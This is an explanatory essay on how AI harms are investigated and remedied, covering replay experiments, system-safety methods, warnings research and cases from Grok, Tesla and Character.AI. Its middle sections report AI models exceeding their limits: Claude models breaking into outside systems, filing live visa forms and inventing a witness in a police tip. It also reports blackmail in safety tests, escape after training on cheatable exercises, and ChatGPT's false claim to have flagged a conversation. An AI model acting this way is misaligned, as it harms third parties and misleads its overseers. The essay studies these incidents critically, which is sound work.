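Suppose OpenAI's analysts had found a hundred conversations like Allan Brooks's. They would know that ChatGPT sometimes draws people into delusions, but not yet what to change, because the correction has to be made where the problem arose, whether in training or in the system prompt. A new system prompt, for example, does not remove a tendency that came from training.

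A chatbot in use has several layers, and any of them can contribute to a harm. Imagine that one on a pharmacy's website has told a customer to stop taking a blood-pressure medicine:

| Layer | What might have gone wrong | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learnt from forum posts by people who distrust medicines | The choice of texts and examples |
| Post-training | Training rewarded replies that users liked, and this customer wanted to stop | The reward signals |
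| System prompt and surrounding software | The prompt said to support customers' choices, or a search tool supplied an outdated leaflet | The prompt or the tool |
| Interface | The screen hid the warning behind a "read more" button | The screen design |
| Deployer's integration | The pharmacy put the chatbot where customers expected a pharmacist | The pharmacy's own procedures |
| User's situation | The customer had side effects and could not see a doctor for weeks | A route to human help |

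The over-agreeable GPT-4o update was mainly a post-training failure, while a well-known American health-care algorithm went wrong because its training data used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Causes in the training data can be hard to prove. Some Claude models, for example, threatened blackmail in safety tests. Anthropic believes this behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic then changed its training data and methods, and that from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards the models stopped blackmailing people in tests. This is good evidence that the changes worked, but weaker evidence that the internet text caused the behaviour, since training against a behaviour may suppress it wherever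 it came from.

### Working backwards from the harm

An investigator starts by preserving the evidence, a step also included in US federal guidance on computer-security incidents. For the pharmacy, this means saving the conversation, the system prompt, any documents the software looked up, anything it carried over from earlier chats, and the model's settings. There may be little time, because companies delete records on a schedule. Containment can also destroy evidence, for instance if engineers overwrite a faulty system prompt without keeping a copy.

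The investigator next identifies the exact version of the model. "ChatGPT" has been the name of many models, and while a provider is trying out an update, different users may get different versions on the same day. The investigator then reconstructs events from before the first message to after the last, including when the pharmacy switched the chatbot on and whether anyone had complained earlier. The chatbot's own account of why it said what it did is not reliable evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any access to the real one. ChatGPT also gave Brooks plausible but false assurances that it had flagged his conversation.

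Once investigators have the sequence, they can replay the conversation with one layer changed. One replay proves little because a model's replies are partly random. If the harmful reply appears in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it won't appear in 20 replays, and it takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Suppose the investigators run 200 replays with the pharmacy's system prompt and 200 without it. If 40 of the first set and 4 of the second are harmful, the prompt clearly makes the harmful reply more likely. If the counts are 10 and 6, the difference could easily be due to chance.

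Anthropic has used this method on a group of serious incidents that it began reporting in July 2026. In these incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes rerunning the models with targeted changes to the test environment to learn how far they had recognised that the systems were real. Anthropic's preliminary view was that the set-up and the models' own tendencies had both contributed.

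Testing whether training caused a harm takes much more work than testing other possible causes, because it requires training a new model. Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. So training of this kind can produce such behaviour. Anthropic still describes it as a hypothesis that flawed exercises contributed to the real break-ins.

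The last step is to look for similar cases, which can reveal a shared cause and how widespread the problem is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three break-ins but missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as severe. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which strongly suggests looking for a shared cause there.

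### Sixteen hours of Grok

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who mention it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. Four days later, xAI posted an explanation from Grok's account. xAI said that an update late on 7 July to code "upstream" of the model had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok received. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

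To find the cause, xAI removed parts of Grok's instructions and compared the results. It blamed three passages, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to match whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. xAI deleted the old instructions and then tested Grok again on the kinds of threads that had triggered the harmful replies.

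This is a good example of replaying a failure with one layer changed, and xAI made its correction in the layer that the experiments had singled out. Its further claim that the cause was independent of the underlying language model is less convincing. The experiments it described varied the instructions, but showing that the model did not matter would have required giving the same instructions to a different model. It seems unlikely that every chatbot told to be blunt and engaging would praise Hitler. A few days before the episode, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, which it removed on 8 July. The old instructions probably triggered the posts, but the newer line and Grok's training may have contributed.

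### When nothing is broken

xAI could at least find something to delete. In other cases the software does what its makers intended and people come to harm anyway. Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University looked for recurring patterns in more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, arrives at six mechanisms, three of them intentional. *Harm by design* covers products such as apps that make fake nude images of real people. *Misuse* means that a user turns an ordinary system to malicious ends, as state-backed hackers did when they used ChatGPT for phishing. *Attacks on AI systems* include prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

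Most unanticipated uses by well-meaning people fall under the three unintentional mechanisms. An *AI failure* is an error, malfunction, decline in performance or biased output. An algorithm in Arkansas set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours even though their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the result wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

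In a *failure of human oversight*, the people who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes do not. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the English test required for a British visa. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, a rate that should have caused alarm. Two staff members had to agree before a flagged result became invalid, yet reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged results, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much and used its result as the starting point for their own judgment.

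*Integration harm* arises when a working system does not suit the place where people use it. After Chicago's police installed ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. Officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to arrest anyone when they arrived. At Starbucks, scheduling software matched staff to predicted customer numbers, and employees' shifts changed constantly and at short notice. Solving this required someone to decide that predictable hours mattered, because better predictions would not have helped and might have made the shifts change even more.

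Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. The true share may be lower because the database relies on news reports, which rarely cover integration harm. One incident can also involve several mechanisms. The harm in the visa case required both bad software and reviewers who trusted it too readily, so an investigator who looked only at the software would have left the reviewers likely to trust another faulty program.

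### Missing control and late feedback

From the 1940s, safety engineers mostly explained accidents as chains of events in which a part broke or a person made a mistake. This worked less well once software became common, because a system can be dangerous even when every part does its job correctly. In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a property of the whole system and accidents as failures to control that system.

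STAMP describes a system as a set of loops in which a *controller* (a person, an organisation or a program) acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller decides what to do using a *process model*, its understanding of what the process is doing. An accident can happen because nobody acts, the action is wrong or late, or feedback does not arrive and the process model goes out of date. In Arkansas, the complaints were feedback, but they did not change the agency's belief that the algorithm worked.

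Leveson and John Thomas turned this into a method for finding hazards, STPA (System Theoretic Process Analysis). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out its four steps, which would look roughly like this for a case such as Brooks's:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system. The loss is damage to a user's mental health, and the hazard is a chatbot that reinforces a delusion for weeks. The boundary takes in what the provider can control, such as the model and the support desk, but not the user's family.
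2. Draw the loops. The provider changes the model, and usage records and complaints come back as feedback.
3. List the *unsafe control actions*, stating who acts or fails to act, how, in what circumstances and with what hazard. Here, the support desk does not pass on a report of psychological harm while the chatbot is still reinforcing the delusion.
4. Work out how each could come about. Perhaps support staff have no category for such a report, or no way to reach the safety team. Each explanation becomes a safety requirement, for example that such reports reach a named person within a day.

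STPA is meant for use during design and throughout a product's life, but after an accident its diagram also helps investigators see which loop failed. Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), written for people with no training in system safety. They developed it by analysing three systems, including a Dutch tool for predicting sepsis in premature babies. They argue that PHASE helps analysts find hazards that build up from several minor problems, consider social causes, connect each harm to somebody who can reduce it, and continue monitoring.

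The evidence for PHASE is three case studies by its designers and comments from four people who tried an early draft. This shows that people can apply the method to AI, but not that it prevents more harm than a simpler checklist. Analysts must also judge where to draw the boundary, since too narrow a boundary leaves out the pharmacy's staffing and too wide a one traces the harm to the health-care system, which no provider can fix.

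### A false murder tip and twenty visa applications

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites. The cases involved no customers and came from Anthropic's own tests and internal use, so the company had the records that investigators usually lack. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, and bypassing restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

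In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip Claude submitted, a statement that the writer recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. The police system happened to mark the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation, so the incident was close to a near miss.

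The visa applications began with a fault in the tests. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that practice versions of the website failed to load, and the models filed 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's live site instead. Officials had not processed any of them when Anthropic found out, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026).

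Several factors contributed to the police tip. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not filling in forms. The test ran on the live internet, and the model made up a witness. According to PyTorch Korea's summary of Anthropic's report (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", a tendency to work around obstacles when the model cannot finish a task as given. Anthropic thinks clearer limits on the tasks might have prevented some of the cases. But customers give Claude vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that monitor what the model does. To contain the problem, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

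It is harder to say why Claude invented a witness. It may have treated the page as an exercise, or it may have treated the page as real and put finishing the task first. A clearer prompt might be enough in the first case, while the second calls for retraining. *Why did my model do that*, an article on the research site Alignment Forum, calls the work of telling such explanations apart *model forensics*. A related article, *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, warns that an investigation often finds only a flaw in the test set-up. Claude's instructions had such a flaw because they did not forbid forms, so the tip cannot show whether Claude would have ignored a ban. A replay on a copy of the site, with forms explicitly forbidden, could show this. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the first model to stop blackmailing people in Anthropic's tests, so correcting that behaviour had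 not prevented a rather different one.

The dates matter as much as the causes. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the dates when Claude sent the tip and when Anthropic found it, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date when the police heard about it.

| Event | Occurrence | Detection | Notification |
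|---|---|---|---|
| First visa application | May 2026 | Later review of test transcripts | Early October |
| 19 more visa applications | August | Later review of test transcripts | Early October |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to detect the fake tip and another nine to give notice of it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires companies to disclose such behaviour. That could shorten the nine days but not the 72, because a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed. The visa applications are an even clearer case of late feedback in Leveson's sense. Noticing the first one in May and then repairing the practice site or cutting off access to the live one would probably have prevented the 19 in August.

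### Where the trail runs out

Few investigators have as much information as Anthropic did. In the pharmacy example, the provider has the model, the pharmacy has the system prompt and the leaflet, and a third company may run the search tool. Each can truthfully say that its own part worked. Outsiders have even less information. Hoffmann sampled 200 incidents and in 48 of them could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary AI system or built one for the purpose, largely because outsiders usually cannot identify the model involved.

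The customer may have deleted the conversation that led to a harm, or the provider may have deleted it under its own privacy rules. Keeping every conversation would help investigators explain some harms, but it would also expose other customers' private conversations to hackers and curious employees. A compromise is to keep a conversation for longer once somebody has reported a harm, though this doesn't help if the conversation was deleted before the report.

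Even complete records can mislead an investigator when a harm has several causes. Suppose an over-agreeable model and a system prompt about supporting customers' choices can each produce the harmful advice on its own in 20% of replays, and the two together produce it no more often. Removing either one changes nothing, so an investigator who changes one layer at a time will wrongly conclude that neither contributed. If the advice appears only when both are present, removing either one stops it, and each company can blame the other. Testing combinations would distinguish these cases, but six layers with two settings each make 64 combinations, or 12,800 replays at 200 apiece. This is feasible for a prompt or a search tool, which a computer can swap in seconds, but not for the training data. Nor can anyone replay the customer's month to see whether an earlier doctor's appointment would have changed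 the outcome.

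## When is a better manual or warning enough, and when must a use be restricted?

Suppose a pharmacy installed a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and opening hours, but thousands of customers have been asking it whether they can stop taking a medicine. After an investigation, the provider and the pharmacy can *support* the new use and make it safer, for instance by connecting the chatbot to an up-to-date medicines database. They can *restrict* it, so that the chatbot explains side effects but hands any question about stopping a prescribed drug to a pharmacist. Or they can *stop* it by having the chatbot decline all medical questions. A warning is easy to add, so they may be tempted to add one and change nothing else.

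### Support, restrict or stop

The argument for support is that some customers the chatbot turns away will ask a general-purpose chatbot that has no access to the database, and others will stop taking their tablets without asking anyone. OpenAI chose support when people began bringing their troubles to ChatGPT. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes plans to send conversations that show acute distress to a slower model that follows safety rules more consistently. OpenAI also promised controls that would let parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and get an alert if the teenager seemed to be in crisis. ChatGPT already reminded people to take breaks during long sessions.

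The objection to harm reduction, that it attracts new users, applies here too. A parent who sees a distress alert in the settings may conclude that ChatGPT is a suitable confidant for an unhappy child. More such conversations can increase total harm even if each one is safer.

Part of this disagreement is about numbers. Let *s* be the share of users whom the safer version harms, and *g* the growth in users that support brings about. If the provider stops the use instead, a share *m* of the users move to another tool, which harms a share *w* of them. Support does less harm if

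(1 + *g*) × *s* < *m* × *w*.

Suppose there are 1,000 users, *s* is 1% and *w* is 3%. If 60% of them would move to the other tool, stopping the use leads to 18 cases of harm and supporting it leads to 10, so support remains better until it attracts 800 more people. If only 20% would move, stopping leads to 6 cases, and support is worse even without growth. This calculation leaves out the good that the use does and assumes that the newcomers would otherwise have come to no harm. But it shows that the two sides would need to find out *s*, *w*, how many users would move, and how many people support would attract.

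The provider cannot find *m* or *w* in its own records. Once it bans a use, the incidents disappear from its logs whether the customers are safe or have gone somewhere worse, so the ban tends to look successful to the provider.

Restricting a use is meant to keep most of the benefit while protecting the people at greatest risk. It works only if the system can tell which people or requests the restriction covers, and users may learn to rephrase their questions to get around it. It can also burden everyone else, for example by requiring proof of age.

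Restricting a use makes the most sense when even a much safer version would occasionally be disastrous. A flat rule is also easy to test and explain. A company has no duty to offer a dangerous service just because someone else offers a worse one. If it did, the harm-reduction argument could justify almost any product. But broad refusals also block harmless requests. For example, a chatbot that declines all medical questions won't tell someone whether they can take a tablet with milk.

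### Five tests for choosing

Whether a warning is enough depends first on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. Some people will miss or ignore any warning, so warnings suit harms that people will notice and can put right. Someone who stops taking vitamins on bad advice can start again tomorrow, but suddenly stopping certain blood-pressure medicines may cause a dangerous rebound within days.

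The third factor is the user's vulnerability. A warning leaves the decision to the user, which is reasonable for a healthy adult with time to think but much less reasonable for a child or a person in a manic episode. The fourth factor is what other help is available. A refusal delays the customer by two minutes if there is a pharmacist at the next counter, but it may leave them with no help at three in the morning in a village without a pharmacy.

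The fifth is whether the system can recognise the use. The name of a prescribed drug next to the word "stop" is fairly easy to detect, while a user's age or state of mind is not. When a use is rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags the wrong people. It may then be better to change how the chatbot answers everyone than to restrict a few users.

These tests should not carry equal weight. Severe and irreversible harm can by itself rule out relying on a warning, whereas the fifth test mainly determines which restrictions are practical. For the pharmacy, the tests favour restriction because the harm can be serious, the request is recognisable, and a pharmacist can take over during the day.

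### How a finding gets into the instructions

Whatever the provider decides, it has to tell people. The instructions for use have several parts with different readers, and a finding may belong in all of them:

| Part | Main reader | What the pharmacy finding would add |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | The pharmacy's managers | The chatbot is not for decisions about starting, stopping or changing a medicine |
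| Known failures | The pharmacy's technical staff | With a system prompt about supporting customers' choices, the model gave harmful advice in 40 of 200 test runs |
| Usage policy | The pharmacy's lawyers and the provider's enforcement staff | Deployers must pass such questions to a qualified person |
| In-product notice | Customers | A message that appears with the question, and a button that calls a pharmacist |
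| Notice to existing users | Pharmacies that already use the chatbot, and their customers | What went wrong, and what to do for anyone who followed the advice |

Unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes, the entry on known failures states when the model fails, so the pharmacy can change its prompt. The notice to existing users is the easiest to forget. A revised manual won't reach a customer who stopped taking her tablets last week, and the provider probably doesn't know her name, so the pharmacy has to contact her.

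The Boeing 737 MAX shows that leaving information out of a manual can be dangerous, and that a manual can sometimes do little to prevent harm. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights MCAS, which was conventional control software and not AI, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, notes that the pilots' manual did not mention the software, that pilots lacked training, that Boeing sold one safety feature as an optional extra, and that the company initially blamed foreign pilots.

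After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining what to do. The pilots of the second aircraft began the procedure but could not regain control. A complete manual might have saved the first aircraft, but the second crash suggests that the instructions were too hard to follow in the few minutes the pilots had. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared readings from two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilots. Pilots also received new training.

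### Why safety engineers rank warnings low

Safety engineers have a standard ranking for such choices, the *hierarchy of controls*. It comes from workplace safety and puts the most reliable kind of measure first:

| Control | In a factory | For the pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic solvent | Give no advice about medicines |
| Substitution | Switch to a milder solvent | Answer only with text that pharmacists have approved |
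| Engineering controls | Put an extractor hood over the vat | Have the software pass risky questions to a pharmacist |
| Administrative controls | Train the workers and put up signs | Write a usage policy, train staff and display warnings |
| Personal protective equipment | Give the workers respirators | Rely on customers to check with a doctor |

The measures at the top work even if nobody is paying attention, but a warning works only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would work only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

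The ranking covers reliability but not what people lose. Eliminating medical advice also eliminates the good advice and may send customers to a worse source. A factory manager who throws out a solvent doesn't have to worry about this. Warnings still make sense for risks that remain after the provider improves the design, or while engineers work on something better.

### Do people heed warnings about AI?

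*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a warning in a randomised experiment with 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice generated by GPT-4o. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong about half the time. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem.

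The results cover cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed wrong advice 44% of the time and correct advice 71% of the time, compared with 56% and 66% for people who didn't see it. The ratio of the correct-advice rate to the wrong-advice rate, which measures how well people distinguish good advice from bad, was 1.62 with the reminder and 1.17 without it, a statistically significant improvement. The ratio did not improve significantly on the jar task, and the reminder did not significantly change the accuracy of people's final answers in either task.

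Two more elaborate measures did no better. One group saw GPT-4o's most uncertain words highlighted in red, and another received hints without a stated answer. On the logic questions, both groups resisted wrong advice more often but also seemed to follow good advice less often. Bo and colleagues warn that even the simple reminder may become less effective as people get used to it, as happens with clinical alerts. Their participants saw it four times, while a daily chatbot user might see it thousands of times.

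Warnings seem to have less effect in personal matters. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

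The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything measured. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective. The largest change was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. Neither stronger label clearly changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. People who saw the stronger labels felt just as understood by the chatbot as people who saw no label.

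The study could not completely rule out a small benefit. For the label that warned only about agreement, the uncertainty range for willingness to make amends reached 0.17 standard deviations, just above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. It also measured intentions after one conversation, not whether anybody apologised. Still, a label that lowers trust without changing the decision is poor protection. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings that a warning doesn't affect, or that people may think the warning applies to others but not to themselves.

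The two experiments are compatible. Someone who doubts advice on a logic question can reread the question, and participants in the logic experiment earned a bonus for getting it right. Someone in a quarrel has nothing comparable to check and may not want to check. This suggests that a warning helps most when it comes with something the user can do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that supports this idea. Sources led people to rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, while explanations led them to rely more on both. Adding sources changes the product, so it ranks above warnings.

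### The disclaimers that disappeared

Chatbots give medical warnings less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They also asked models that accept images to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. They counted a disclaimer only if the reply stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

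For the written questions, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, where the pharmacy's customers would have needed one. For images, Sharma and colleagues report a drop from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% is hard to reconcile with their results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its replies, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a clear decline from 19.6%.

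The models that interpreted images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, perhaps because developers judged the disclaimers less necessary. Sharma and colleagues could not establish the reason because companies do not publish how they make such changes. They argue that every medical reply should carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. But they measured what the models wrote, not what patients did, and the experiments on warnings give little reason to think that a standard sentence in every reply would protect many people. A disclaimer that appeared only when the advice could be dangerous, with a way to reach a pharmacist, would be more likely to protect them. The decline may matter more as a sign that a safeguard can disappear over several versions without announcement.

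### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers a Tesla within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Some drivers stopped watching the road. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them.

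These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention. NHTSA concluded that the warnings did not keep drivers engaged. It also criticised the design because automatic steering switched off if a driver adjusted the steering by hand, which could discourage drivers from taking part. The rival systems it tested paused and then resumed by themselves. A product's name is probably the only part of its instructions that every user reads, and NHTSA objected that "Autopilot" suggests the driver isn't in control, while competitors use words like "assist".

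In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, although Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) notes that the company did not agree with the regulator's findings. The recall was a software update, which Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* told owners they would receive over the air at no cost. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

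- larger warning text, higher on the screen, in two models;
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the lever, after which steering by hand turns off the cruise control too, and the car slows noticeably.

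Most of these items strengthen the warnings or the penalties for ignoring them. The last one is a design change, meant for drivers who don't realise that they have turned off the automatic steering. However, on cars already on the road it was off by default, and drivers could switch it on or off even while driving. Nothing in the list prevents people from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Preventing that would have come closer to eliminating the hazard.

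NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update by January 2026, but it is unclear whether the update worked. When NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate (*EA22002 Close Resume*). By then it had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. With the cabin camera covered, its test centre also found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

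Twenty crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. The twenty crashes in the first four and a half months after the recall began amount to between four and five a month. This much lower rate is not enough to show that the remedy reduced crashes, because the cars received the update gradually, the count was preliminary, and Tesla had separately released other updates that addressed some of the same crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with and without the remedy, which would allow a much fairer comparison.

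The regulator doesn't appear to have closed the query as of early December 2026. CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* still listed Autopilot as under investigation in October 2025, when the regulator opened a separate inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States, leaving only cruise control that adapts to traffic. *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles* (Ro, 2026) gives California's threat to suspend Tesla's licences over misleading advertising as the likely reason. This removes the hazard from new cars but not from the two million older ones. Buyers who want automatic steering can still pay for Full Self-Driving. *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* (Marquette, 2026) reports that in March the regulator widened another investigation,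 into how that system copes with poor driving conditions, to more than three million cars.

In another Tesla case, some cars braked for no reason, and Tesla changed the software in early 2022. TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026. The decline may overstate the improvement, since the 300 may have accumulated over a longer period and people may have lost interest in reporting. The regulator closed the case in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This fix changed what the car did and required nothing of the driver, which may be why it seems to have worked better.

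Updating the system can also fail to fix the problem. Waymo updated its driverless taxis because they were passing stopped school buses, and completed the update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and opened a recall query.

### Keeping minors out

On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of such conversations, and his mother sued the company in October 2024. Character.AI first added measures from the lower end of the ranking, including a clearer reminder that the characters were not real people, a notice after an hour's use, and a pop-up with a suicide helpline. It then gave users under 18 a separate, more cautious model. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25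 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Under-18s could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories.

Most of the five tests support the restriction, because the possible harm was death and the users were children. The weak point is recognising those children, since teenagers can give a false date of birth. The company said it would therefore also estimate age from behaviour and use an outside age-checking service. These estimates will let some 16-year-olds through, and some adults will have to prove their age.

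There is little public evidence about how the restriction affected teenagers. Character.AI can count the hours of chat on accounts it believes belong to minors, but blocking them necessarily lowers that number. The company cannot see how many moved to another companion app, perhaps one without a helpline pop-up, or how many spent the time with friends. Some were probably attached to a character and found the loss painful, which is a reason to reduce access gradually, as the company did. A survey following the same teenagers before and after November 2025 would be much better evidence than the company's logs.

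### Illinois and AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois restricted AI therapy by law. Companies may not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and licensed therapists may not let AI make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for notes on recorded sessions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

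The argument for the law is strong. People looking for therapy are often vulnerable, and the word "therapist" implies training and duties that a chatbot lacks. A warning in small print would do little to correct that impression. The restriction is also easier to enforce than one based on users' age or state of mind, because officials can read what a company advertises.

The Illinois law's weakness is that it applies to what a company offers, not to what people do. Someone in Chicago can still tell a general-purpose chatbot about a panic attack, as long as the provider doesn't present the chatbot as therapy. But Ash, an app built for therapy, stopped serving people in Illinois. The law may therefore move some people from purpose-built products to general ones, which are harder to test. Such a shift would match the harm-reduction argument's prediction, but it would count against the law only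 if the purpose-built apps were safer.

When an app leaves Illinois, it shows that the company responded to the law, but not that patients benefited. Researchers could check for a benefit by surveying people with anxiety or depression in Illinois and in a neighbouring state without such a law, and comparing how their use of therapists, therapy apps and general chatbots changed after August 2025. If more people in Illinois had started seeing a therapist, that would suggest the law helped. If they had mostly switched to a general chatbot, the state would have more reason to regulate how those chatbots respond to people in distress.

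## How are decision-support tools corrected?

A chatbot's user usually decides alone whether to follow its advice, but with a decision-support tool, a professional such as a doctor, judge or loan officer makes that decision. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how such tools go wrong, because they record what the software recommended, what the staff did and what happened to the patient.

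### Harm from the tool and the professional together

The professional is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. *Over-reliance* means following the tool when the professional's own judgement would have been better. In a German experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

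*Alert fatigue* is the opposite problem, in which people who get many false alarms start to dismiss the true ones too. Correcting one problem can worsen the other. If a hospital lowers the threshold for an alert because staff too readily assumed that patients without alerts were fine, the tool will miss fewer patients but raise more false alarms.

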